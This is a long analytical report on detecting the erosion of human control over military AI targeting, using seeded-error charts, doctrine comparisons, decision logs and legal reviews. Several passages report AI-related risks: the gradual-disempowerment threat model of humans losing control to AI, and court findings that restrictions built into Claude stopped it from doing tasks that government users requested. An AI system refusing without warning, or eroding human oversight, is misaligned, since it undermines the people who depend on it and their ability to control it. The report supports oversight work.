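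Hospitals face the same choice between fewer false alarms and faster detection. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used four years of births at a Bristol hospital to calculate a baseline rate of babies born in poor condition, then applied the chart to the following year's records. For first-time mothers, raising the chart's alarm limit from 1.0 to 1.5 would have increased the average interval between false alarms from 1,730 births to 4,420, but also the average delay in detecting a real 50 percent rise from 710 births to 1,300. They chose the lower limit because they considered a missed decline worse than an unnecessary investigation. A targeting unit has at least as much reason to choose a lower limit, provided that officers don't get so many false alarms that they start ignoring them.

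An alarm does not prove that operators have become less careful. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a study of English hospitals, estimates that chance alone could explain about one in five alerts, even with high thresholds. Sibanda and Sibanda recommend checking the data first, then looking for the cause.

The unit's misses also rise gradually, whereas statisticians usually judge these charts by how they respond to a sudden change. In the standard model in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021), the average jumps once to a new level and stays there. The detection delays published for such jumps therefore do not apply to erosion, and a monitor should simulate slow declines before choosing her settings.

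### What can make the chart misleading

The chart treats the baseline of 5 misses a month as exact, but one month of data is too little to establish it. A unit that misses 5 of 50 seeded errors could have a true miss rate from about 3 to 22 percent. If the true rate is 14 percent, the unit will average 7 misses a month without any decline, and false alarms will be common. A baseline year with 600 seeded errors and 60 misses would narrow the range to about 8 to 13 percent.

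New software is harder to handle because it may produce mistakes that are easier or harder to notice, so the old baseline no longer fits. Setting a new baseline after each update addresses this but can hide erosion completely. Suppose the unit updates its software every six months, each time resetting the chart to zero and taking the current number of misses as normal. If misses keep rising by half a miss a month and the margin stays at 2, the chart's expected value never exceeds 1.5, well below the alarm level. After three years, the operators miss 23 errors out of 50.

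A better approach is to test operators on the old and new versions of the software side by side for a while, using the same seeded errors. The monitor can then estimate how much of a change comes from the software and adjust the original chart instead of starting again. Using the same errors also helps when staff change, although new staff can be part of the erosion. If the army replaces experienced analysts with beginners, the monitor should leave the resulting decline on the chart.

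New missions can make the errors themselves harder to spot. Surgeons' charts adjust for each patient's expected risk of death, so the death of a low-risk patient raises the chart more than the death of a high-risk one. A targeting unit could likewise give more weight to a missed easy error than to a missed hard one, if it had enough past results to estimate their difficulty. Sibanda and Sibanda could not build a good model of risk, so they charted first-time mothers and other mothers separately. This left fewer cases on each chart, and each extra chart is another source of false alarms.

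These problems also affect research on lost skills, such as studies of colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4 percent. But the study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after it, so the season or a different mix of patients might explain the fall.

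*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant decline in Norway. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped, but the range of uncertainty includes a fall to about 23 percent. Reliably detecting a change of five percentage points takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase, and these doctors performed just over 1,000. The mix of patients also changed, as the share of examinations done because of symptoms rose from 61 percent at first to 68 percent at the end. The two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian result is too uncertain to contradict the Polish one.

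A targeting unit that runs fewer tests will detect a decline later. If the imaginary unit tests 50 seeded errors every three months instead of every month, the expected alarm moves from month 10 to month 15, by which time operators miss 25% of the errors. Several small units could combine their results to get more cases, but a careful unit's results might then mask a careless unit's errors.

Operators who recognise the test can keep the chart flat while their ordinary reviews get worse. American airport screening is a civilian example of repeated testing during real work. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), software adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags. Managers check the results every month, and screeners who identify too few of these images must take more training.

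That rule gives screeners a reason to stay alert, but also to learn what the artificial images look like. In a military unit, a commander whose promotion depends on the score could coach operators on the test cases or ask for easier ones. People outside the unit should write the seeded errors and keep changing them. To keep the results comparable, they can reserve some of the original cases and use them rarely. The airport agency also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. At the time of the report, it ran about 6,500 a year and reported trends every six months. If screeners do well on the images but increasingly fail the covert tests, they have probably learned to recognize the artificial images.

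Missing results can mislead too. GAO found that some airports had not reported their results on the artificial images, which limited the agency's ability to evaluate its screeners. In October 2016 the agency issued new procedures for collecting and submitting the data, according to GAO. In a targeting unit, the missing months might well be the busiest, when officers cancel the test to save time and operators have the least time to check anything.

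A baseline can also be set too late. If the US Army had started a chart for its Patriot crews just before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the baseline would have reflected years of reduced experience and training. The crews could have stayed at that level without triggering an alarm. A monitor can partly guard against this by setting a minimum score in advance or by comparing current crews with older exercise records. Neither method would reveal the original level if nobody had measured it.

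### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar decline across whole societies. It argues that small improvements in AI could reduce human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. As machines replace human work and thinking, people would have less control through formal means such as voting and consumer choice, and would lose the influence they have because institutions need their work.

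The paper calls for ways to detect and measure lost influence, and for research into thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover it. It warns that outside reference points may be missing. If several institutions change together, comparing them with each other may not show how far all of them have moved, which is the problem of the late baseline on a much larger scale. A version of the paper for a machine learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is labelled a position paper, meaning it argues for a view.

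*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Monitoring a targeting unit does not depend on that assumption. The Patriot crews' ability to supervise their weapon declined before 2003, long before today's AI systems existed.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the idea to armed forces. They expect military leaders to replace human operators with machines, which are faster and possibly cheaper, until operations become too complex for people to oversee. They warn that the small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. As an example of the human judgment that could be lost, they cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of five American missiles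 to be a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest detecting such losses with methods similar to time series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time. This is consistent with using repeated tests and a fixed baseline. They say these methods "might" reveal disempowerment before its worst effects, but they think researchers first need to define it formally. They do not specify an indicator, a baseline or an alarm threshold.

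These are proposals, not results from military monitoring. Fujimoto and Benz name no armed force that runs such a series, although a secret one could exist. Kahn and colleagues described behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited, and they tested their West Point cadets only once. A first step would be to test the same cadets again after a year or two in a unit that uses targeting software.

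## Tracking changes in doctrine, policy and contracts

Official texts, like test scores, need a fixed baseline. A monitor should compare each new edition of a directive with both the previous edition and the oldest one she has. One person can do this without access to operators. But the comparison shows only what an armed force permits or orders, and officers may do something else.

### Which phrases to follow

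Most of a military text has no bearing on human control, but the verb that describes the human's role usually does. If a drafter replaces "approve" with "monitor", for example, the operator moves from in the loop to on the loop. If she is then too busy or confused to respond, the system acts anyway, whereas before it would not have acted without her approval.

A monitor should note who approves weapons, as opposed to attacks, and when. In the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense required senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If a revision dropped the first approval, these officials would not review a weapon until the department had already spent a great deal of money on it.

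Exceptions matter as much as the rule, because they could become routine without any change to the directive. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. A provision summarised by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason and the expected duration. It also allows a classified annex, so the public might learn little from the notices.

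Changing a definition changes the meaning of every sentence that uses it. The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "human operators did not intend to be the targets". If a later edition referred instead to targets outside the system's settings, an attack that destroyed a bus matching those settings would no longer count as unintended, even if the operator never meant to hit it.

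The monitor also has to read the right text for her question. Instead of the directive, she needs targeting doctrine to learn how officers choose what to attack, and contracts to find any limits on what a supplier's software may do.

### How to obtain the texts

The Pentagon publishes its directives on an official website, but each new edition cancels the old one. A university web archive still holds the 2012 directive. Monitors should save their own copy of each edition and record the date they found it. Plain-text copies are easier to compare by computer, but they may be incomplete. AGORA's copy of the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits the introductory material, so monitors should check any difference against the official file.

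Search terms go out of date too. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025. A search for "Secretary of Defense" would miss the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which is addressed to the "Secretary of War".

Some texts are unclassified but still hard to get. The Pentagon used to publish editions of its joint targeting doctrine, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The newest public edition dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. For later editions, outsiders depend on journalists who have seen a copy, and they usually quote only a few sentences. Readers can then confirm that a phrase appears in the doctrine, but they can't see what the surrounding text adds to it.

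A published text may still change. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced a recent memo on counter-drone weapons with a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Someone who kept only the newest version could not tell what the correction had changed.

### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive on 21 November 2012. It was not meant to keep autonomy out of the armed forces. That summer the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

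The department amended the text on 8 May 2017 and described the changes as administrative. In the paragraph on foreign sales, for example, the amendment changed only which document sets out the approval procedure. Edits like this are the most common false alarms when comparing texts, and a quick reading is enough to dismiss them.

The 2023 edition replaced the whole text and needed more careful reading. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch compared the two editions and found that the new one dropped the word "human", but its glossary defined an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The glossary makes the deletion harmless, although the change looks alarming to anyone who reads only the definition of the weapon. The deletion would matter if a later edition also changed the glossary, for instance by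 allowing software to be an operator, and neither edit would look dramatic by itself.

Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite of the directive, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The rewrite took account of advances in AI, set up a senior oversight group and clarified which office does what. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 text, annotated the new one in *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023), where his think tank introduced the new directive as the first major policy update since 2012. Both descriptions are defensible, because the department rewrote a lot of text but kept the main rules. One of those rules is that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, as Garamone (2023) notes in the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

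The two editions do not show how the department applied those rules. When asked about the review process in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on it "with regard to any particular weapon system" (DefenseScoop, 2023). Outsiders can tell that the requirement for a senior review stayed in place for more than ten years, but not how many weapons were reviewed, how many failed, or whether the reviewers became more lenient.

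### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new joint targeting doctrine without publishing it, replacing the September 2024 edition. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and named two key changes: more material on reducing harm to civilians and a new chapter on AI and the future of targeting.

That chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that "a human initiates actions", and forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

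Their use of "in the loop" differs from the usual one, which depends on who approves an action, not who initiates it. If a decision-support system proposes a strike and waits for an officer's approval, the officer is in the loop in the usual sense, but the AI arguably initiated the action. The quoted passages also don't define "actions", which could include pointing a drone's camera at a road or launching a missile at a car on it. If the term covers only the camera, the chapter describes a modest change, but if it includes the missile, the chapter describes a move from human approval to a human veto, which is the change that Bode and Watts found in air defence.

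The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply describes the present, so it does not contradict the doctrine chapter, which concerns the future. But the word "critical" lets officials decide which decisions the promise covers. The second claim is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, unless the Pentagon does not count the gun's older software as AI. Horowitz does count such software as AI, of a deterministic, old-fashioned kind.

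The doctrine itself warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", because AI can process intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

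These passages show that the drafters understood the danger of automation bias, but they are weak safeguards because they set no minimum review time and no limit on the number of recommendations per officer. A commander whose staff spend 20 seconds on each target could claim to be exercising caution. The drafters were more concrete about speed. They expected AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to attacking it and to "increase the tempo of operations", and a commander can measure both. An officer under pressure is more likely to pursue a goal that her superiors can measure.

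More automation could still improve some decisions. Several targeting experts hope software will check proposed targets against public sources such as online maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. That would strengthen human control if the person had time to investigate, which a seeded-error test could check.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the overdue update

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update must be consistent with a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

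The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. Someone who approves each attack could meet this definition, but so could someone who reviews the results the next morning and adjusts the settings. The word "human" appears only once in the memorandum, in a complaint that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". That count proves little, since the memorandum also requires accountability at every level of command and leaves the details to the directive. Still, monitors can check whether the directive's next edition keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or replaces it with "controllable".

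No updated directive was publicly known by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or issued the directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so a published directive might not contain the whole policy. Until a new version is published, the 2023 edition is the latest baseline available to outsiders.

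Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks, and how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops by autonomous weapons or through faulty targeting recommendations. He warned that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that a host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Letters like this are useful to a monitor even if nobody answers them, because they publicly record what a legislator thought the old text guaranteed.

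Others in Congress think the directive covers too little. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would extend it to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover decision-support systems such as those that recommended targets in Gaza. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, called the extension a "big change". Through this draft and the Senate committee's draft on appropriate human judgment, Congress could write part of the policy before the Pentagon publishes its own version.

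### Telling a change of wording from a change of practice

An edit is more likely to affect practice if it changes who has to act, when, or what happens if they do nothing. The memo on weapons against drones, for example, changed how officials approve the weapons but not the rules for using them. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, lists the changes. Lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to a task force.

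Each of these is defensible, since drones do threaten American bases and duplicate reviews waste time. But the announcement mentions no equivalent duty to explain an approval, so approving is now less work for a busy official than refusing. Someone who checked only the rules of use would have found them unchanged. Comparing the number of refusals per year before and after the memo would be a better way to judge its effect.

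The table applies the same reasoning to the main American texts.

| Earlier wording | Later wording | Likely effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| "Human operator" (2012 directive) | "Operator", defined as a person (2023 directive) | None, because of the definition |
| One document sets the procedure for foreign sales (2012) | Another document does (2017) | None |
| A human initiates actions (current practice, in the words of the 2026 doctrine) | AI initiates actions and a human monitors (future systems) | Large if the actions include attacks and units adopt it |
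| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (2012 and 2023) | "Controllable" systems (June 2026 memorandum) | Unknown until the updated directive is public |
| Services may repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons | They may not, unless a material change creates a new risk (late 2026) | Fewer chances to notice a problem, under the same rules of use |

To find out whether practice followed, a monitor needs evidence beyond the text. Training manuals, unit orders and software settings reflect what people do more closely, and most of them have dates. Test results and review times are better still. Suppose a unit's average review time is five minutes in March, the army issues a new doctrine in April, and the average is one minute in May. The doctrine probably contributed to the drop. If the average had instead fallen from five minutes to one over the year before the doctrine, the drafters may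 only have written down what the unit was already doing.

Practice can also change without any new text, as the Patriot crews' training did between the two wars with Iraq, so an unchanged directive is weak evidence that human control remains intact. Inferring from new text that control has eroded is also risky, because armed forces sometimes write about future systems that they never build.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

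Organisation and budgets show what an armed force is preparing to do on a large scale. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to speed up the use of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team called Project Agincourt would spend a year preparing the command and testing a way of buying weapons that links combat units directly with manufacturers. The United States has 11 commands of this rank, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

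An internal memo of 30 November required the team to direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin work by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange".

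The command is still a plan. According to the memo, if Congress passes no law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent writes that a new command of this kind requires legislation. The National Law Review partly disagrees, citing a statute that lets the president create a command and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Review's account is more convincing, given the statute and the example of Space Command.

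None of this shows a loss of human control. An unmanned aircraft can have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision, and most of the Ukrainian drones that inspired the plan began that way. A specialised command might strengthen control, because careers in robotics could produce more experienced operators than the Patriot had in 2003. The mission statement mentions speed and cost but not human judgment, though that omission is weak evidence that safeguards are missing.

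The details that follow will be more informative. One is the number of operators for each weapon. If the army buys ten times as many drones and trains twice as many operators, each operator will have five times as many drones to supervise. Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review, so staffing plans for those units should appear before then. Another is who tests the weapons. A joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A commander whose job is to field weapons quickly has a reason to accept a favourable test result, so a monitor should find out whether the testers also report to someone else.

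### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can limit the use of software even where the law does not. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a policy early in 2026 that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, after months of negotiation, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

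Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company argued in court that the government was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could make its software fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, also objected to them on principle, writing after the appeal ruling that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

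The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws, along with a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors from doing business with it. She said the government acted out of a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and found no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story.

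On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic said it might ask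 the full court to review the decision.

The majority's practical concern is serious. If software refuses a task without warning during an operation, the commander has less control and people may die. Openly stated limits reduce this danger because a commander can plan around them. The disagreement about the overseas operation suggests that these limits were not clear enough to plan around. Either side's drafting could be at fault, and it does not follow that a supplier should have no limits.

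Use limits help monitors partly because someone may object to them. The dispute put on record that the Pentagon wanted no contractual barrier to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. It did not show that the Pentagon intended to build any with Claude. Horowitz, who thinks Anthropic is probably right about the limits of language models, told Schneider that the department was not doing this or talking about it. Monitors could also learn from the model's refusals. If a supplier logged each refused request by type, a rise in requests to select targets without approval would be an early sign of changing practice. However, the supplier may not see what happens on classified networks, and a model can also refuse harmless requests that it misreads.

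Use limits protect less than the debate about them suggests. Each limit covers one product, and the Pentagon can buy another or build its own. The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" is also narrow, and Horowitz complains that nobody knows exactly what it means. Suppose an army used a language model to summarise intelligence about suspects, and an officer approved each strike after 20 seconds. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably not apply because a person approved every strike, even though the officer's control would be close to a formality. A limit on decision support would have to require something an auditor could check, such as independent evidence for each target.

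The June memorandum makes such limits less likely. It requires the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or alter an AI system that government personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is slightly narrower because it covers what companies do, not what they wish, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on the difference. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two presidential advisers, but outsiders are unlikely to see those reports.

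### Britain, China and Russia

British military doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent. A weapon that picks targets from sensor data without understanding intent would count as automated under that definition, but as autonomous under the American directive. A British promise not to use autonomous weapons therefore ruled out much less than an American reader might assume. Anyone comparing two countries' policies first needs to check how each defines its terms.

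British statements about the human's role have also changed since Lord Astor's assurance in 2014 that a human assessed every target. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published a policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The 2022 wording covers more of a weapon's life but requires less human involvement at the moment of attack. The comparison is imperfect because Lord Astor was describing current operations, while the ministry was setting policy for future weapons. The change in wording is not evidence that British officers now assess fewer targets, but a member of Parliament could reasonably ask whether the 2014 statement is still true.

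China's best-known text is a position paper that it submitted to the United Nations talks in 2018. It supported a ban on weapons that meet a demanding set of criteria, including no human intervention during the whole process and no way to stop the weapon after launch. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon with a working stop button, even if nobody ever used it. Russia has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Both countries made these statements to diplomats, and neither is known to have published an internal directive as detailed as the American one. A monitor can follow changes in their diplomatic wording but has almost no domestic policy text to compare it with. The June memorandum claims that competitors neglect human oversight. This may be correct, but the memorandum cites no evidence, and the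 public texts of China and Russia are not enough to confirm or refute it.

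## Keeping records and reporting incidents

To judge whether officers' control over strikes has eroded, an investigator has to reconstruct how they made thousands of separate decisions, because doctrine shows only what they were allowed to do. This is possible only if the unit recorded the decisions at the time. Officers change posts every few years, and few could say even a month later which image they had looked at before approving a target.

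### What a decision log should contain

A useful log records at least six items for every recommendation: what the software proposed, what evidence it showed, how long the reviewer took, what she decided, which version of the software she used, and what happened afterwards. The table shows one entry from a fictional targeting unit.

| Item | Entry | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Strike building 114, a suspected weapons store; score 74 out of 100; one of 240 recommendations that shift | What did the software propose, and how much other work was waiting? |
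| Evidence shown | Satellite image, 11 months old (opened); report on intercepted calls, six days old (not opened) | Could the reviewer have noticed a mistake, and where did she look? |
| Time taken | On screen at 14:02:10, decision at 14:03:05 | How long did the review last? |
| Decision | Reviewer 7 approved without changes | Who decided, and did she alter anything? |
| Software version | 4.2, in use for nine days; minimum score 70 (80 in version 4.1) | Had the machine changed? |
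| Outcome | Missile hit at 16:40; three days later, analysts identified the building as a furniture workshop | Was the recommendation right? |

The full entry shows that the reviewer spent 55 seconds on an old image and never opened the newer report, while a simple approval record would contain only the decision. The entry also shows that version 4.1 would not have recommended the building, because its score of 74 was below that version's minimum. An investigator can then ask who lowered the minimum and whether anyone added staff to review the extra recommendations.

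A log entry cannot show what the reviewer understood or what evidence the software left out. A single entry also cannot show that human control is eroding, but a year of entries could show reviews getting shorter or more reports going unopened. The log also has to include rejected and expired recommendations.

The log should store a copy of the evidence, not a link to it. If a reviewer approves a target in May and someone updates the satellite image in June, a link would show investigators the newer image and make her look more careless than she was. The unit should also keep each old version of the software so that investigators can run the same data through it again. Keeping these records gets harder when several programs work together. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders,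 NDTV reported. A log for such a network would have to record what each program passed to the next, or nobody could tell which one made a mistake.

Software can fill in most of these items without taking any of the reviewer's time. Recording the outcome takes more work, since analysts may never learn who was in a building. In that case they should enter "unknown" instead of assuming that the strike was correct. Written reasons are also valuable, but a reviewer who has to give 240 of them in a shift will paste the same sentence each time. Asking for a reason in one randomly chosen case out of 20 would leave her with 12 to write. People in the unit should be able to add dated corrections but not change old entries, and someone outside the unit should hold a second copy of the records.

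### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would make some of this record-keeping a legal duty. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require records of "target selection data and logic" for autonomous weapons and military AI systems, and the systems would have to give operators enough data to monitor them. Operators would also have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and end an attack, and the systems would need a fail-safe that returns them to manual control.

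Those records would help explain why the software picked building 114. They might not include the 55 seconds or the unopened report, because those concern the reviewer. The "logic" of modern AI is also hard to record, because a system that learned from examples has no list of rules to print. With the inputs and the old version of the software, investigators can at least repeat the result and see what would have changed it.

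Most of the language comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) says operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and manually deactivate "any deployed AI-enabled system", which could include decision-support software. The committee also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which mentions the power to supervise or stop a weapon but adds "when appropriate given system design". If that qualifier became law, a manufacturer could argue that its weapon is too fast for a stop command to be appropriate.

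The draft would make the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, responsible for checking that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Realistic tests need ranges, staff and people to play the enemy, so the office would probably test fewer systems or rely more on manufacturers' data. Section 917 of the draft would also give a new command for autonomous systems its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review. That command could end up testing weapons it is under pressure to field.

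The draft's incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A similar proposal in the House of Representatives, described in Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, defines incidents to include events in which an AI system "could foreseeably cause" unintended harm. Both Pentagon staff and contractors could report them.

Both proposals focus on machine failures. An officer who approves 240 targets without reading the evidence has not caused one, and the software may have worked as designed. To detect erosion, the repository would also have to count cases in which a reviewer approved a wrong recommendation and someone else stopped it. It would also need a record of total use, because ten incidents in 100 uses are far more worrying than ten in 100,000. An earlier bill, AGORA's *AWARE Act of 2024* (2024), would have provided that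 record by requiring the Pentagon to keep a ledger of every use of the systems it covered.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The committee sent its draft to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited military action against Iran and the bill's total cost, not the rules on AI. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. Some form of incident reporting has a better chance of becoming law than the other provisions because both chambers' bills contain it.

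### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

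The reviewing lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The answers are unlikely to change after the army buys a rifle, but they can change with every update to a weapon's software. A loitering munition might pass review because it reliably recognises tanks in a desert. A year later, the army retrains it to recognise pickup trucks and uses it in a city. The original review is still accurate for the version the lawyers examined, but it doesn't cover the one soldiers are now using.

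A guide that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2006 advises states to review a weapon again after they modify it. This doesn't help if nobody considers an update to be a modification. Decision-support software might also escape review altogether, since it is debatable whether a program that ranks targets is a means or method of warfare. A practical rule would therefore name the events that trigger a new review:

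- The supplier retrains the software, or a commander lowers the score at which it recommends a target.
- A unit uses the system against a new kind of target or in a new setting.
- The number of recommendations per reviewer doubles, or the armed force removes another check on which the first review relied.
- Reviewers' results on seeded-error tests fall below an agreed minimum.
- Two incidents turn out to have the same cause.

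This list, unlike the one in Directive 3000.09, includes changes to the operators' work. A full legal review after every small update would be unworkable, so a short technical test could come first. The lawyers would then have to repeat their review only if the system behaved differently.

An expiry date on verification would catch some changes that nobody thought to list. According to PolicyRisk's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the department's verification of a system under the Coons–Reed bill would last three years. That is long for software, since a program updated monthly would go through 36 versions before anyone had to verify it again.

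### The strike on the school in Minab

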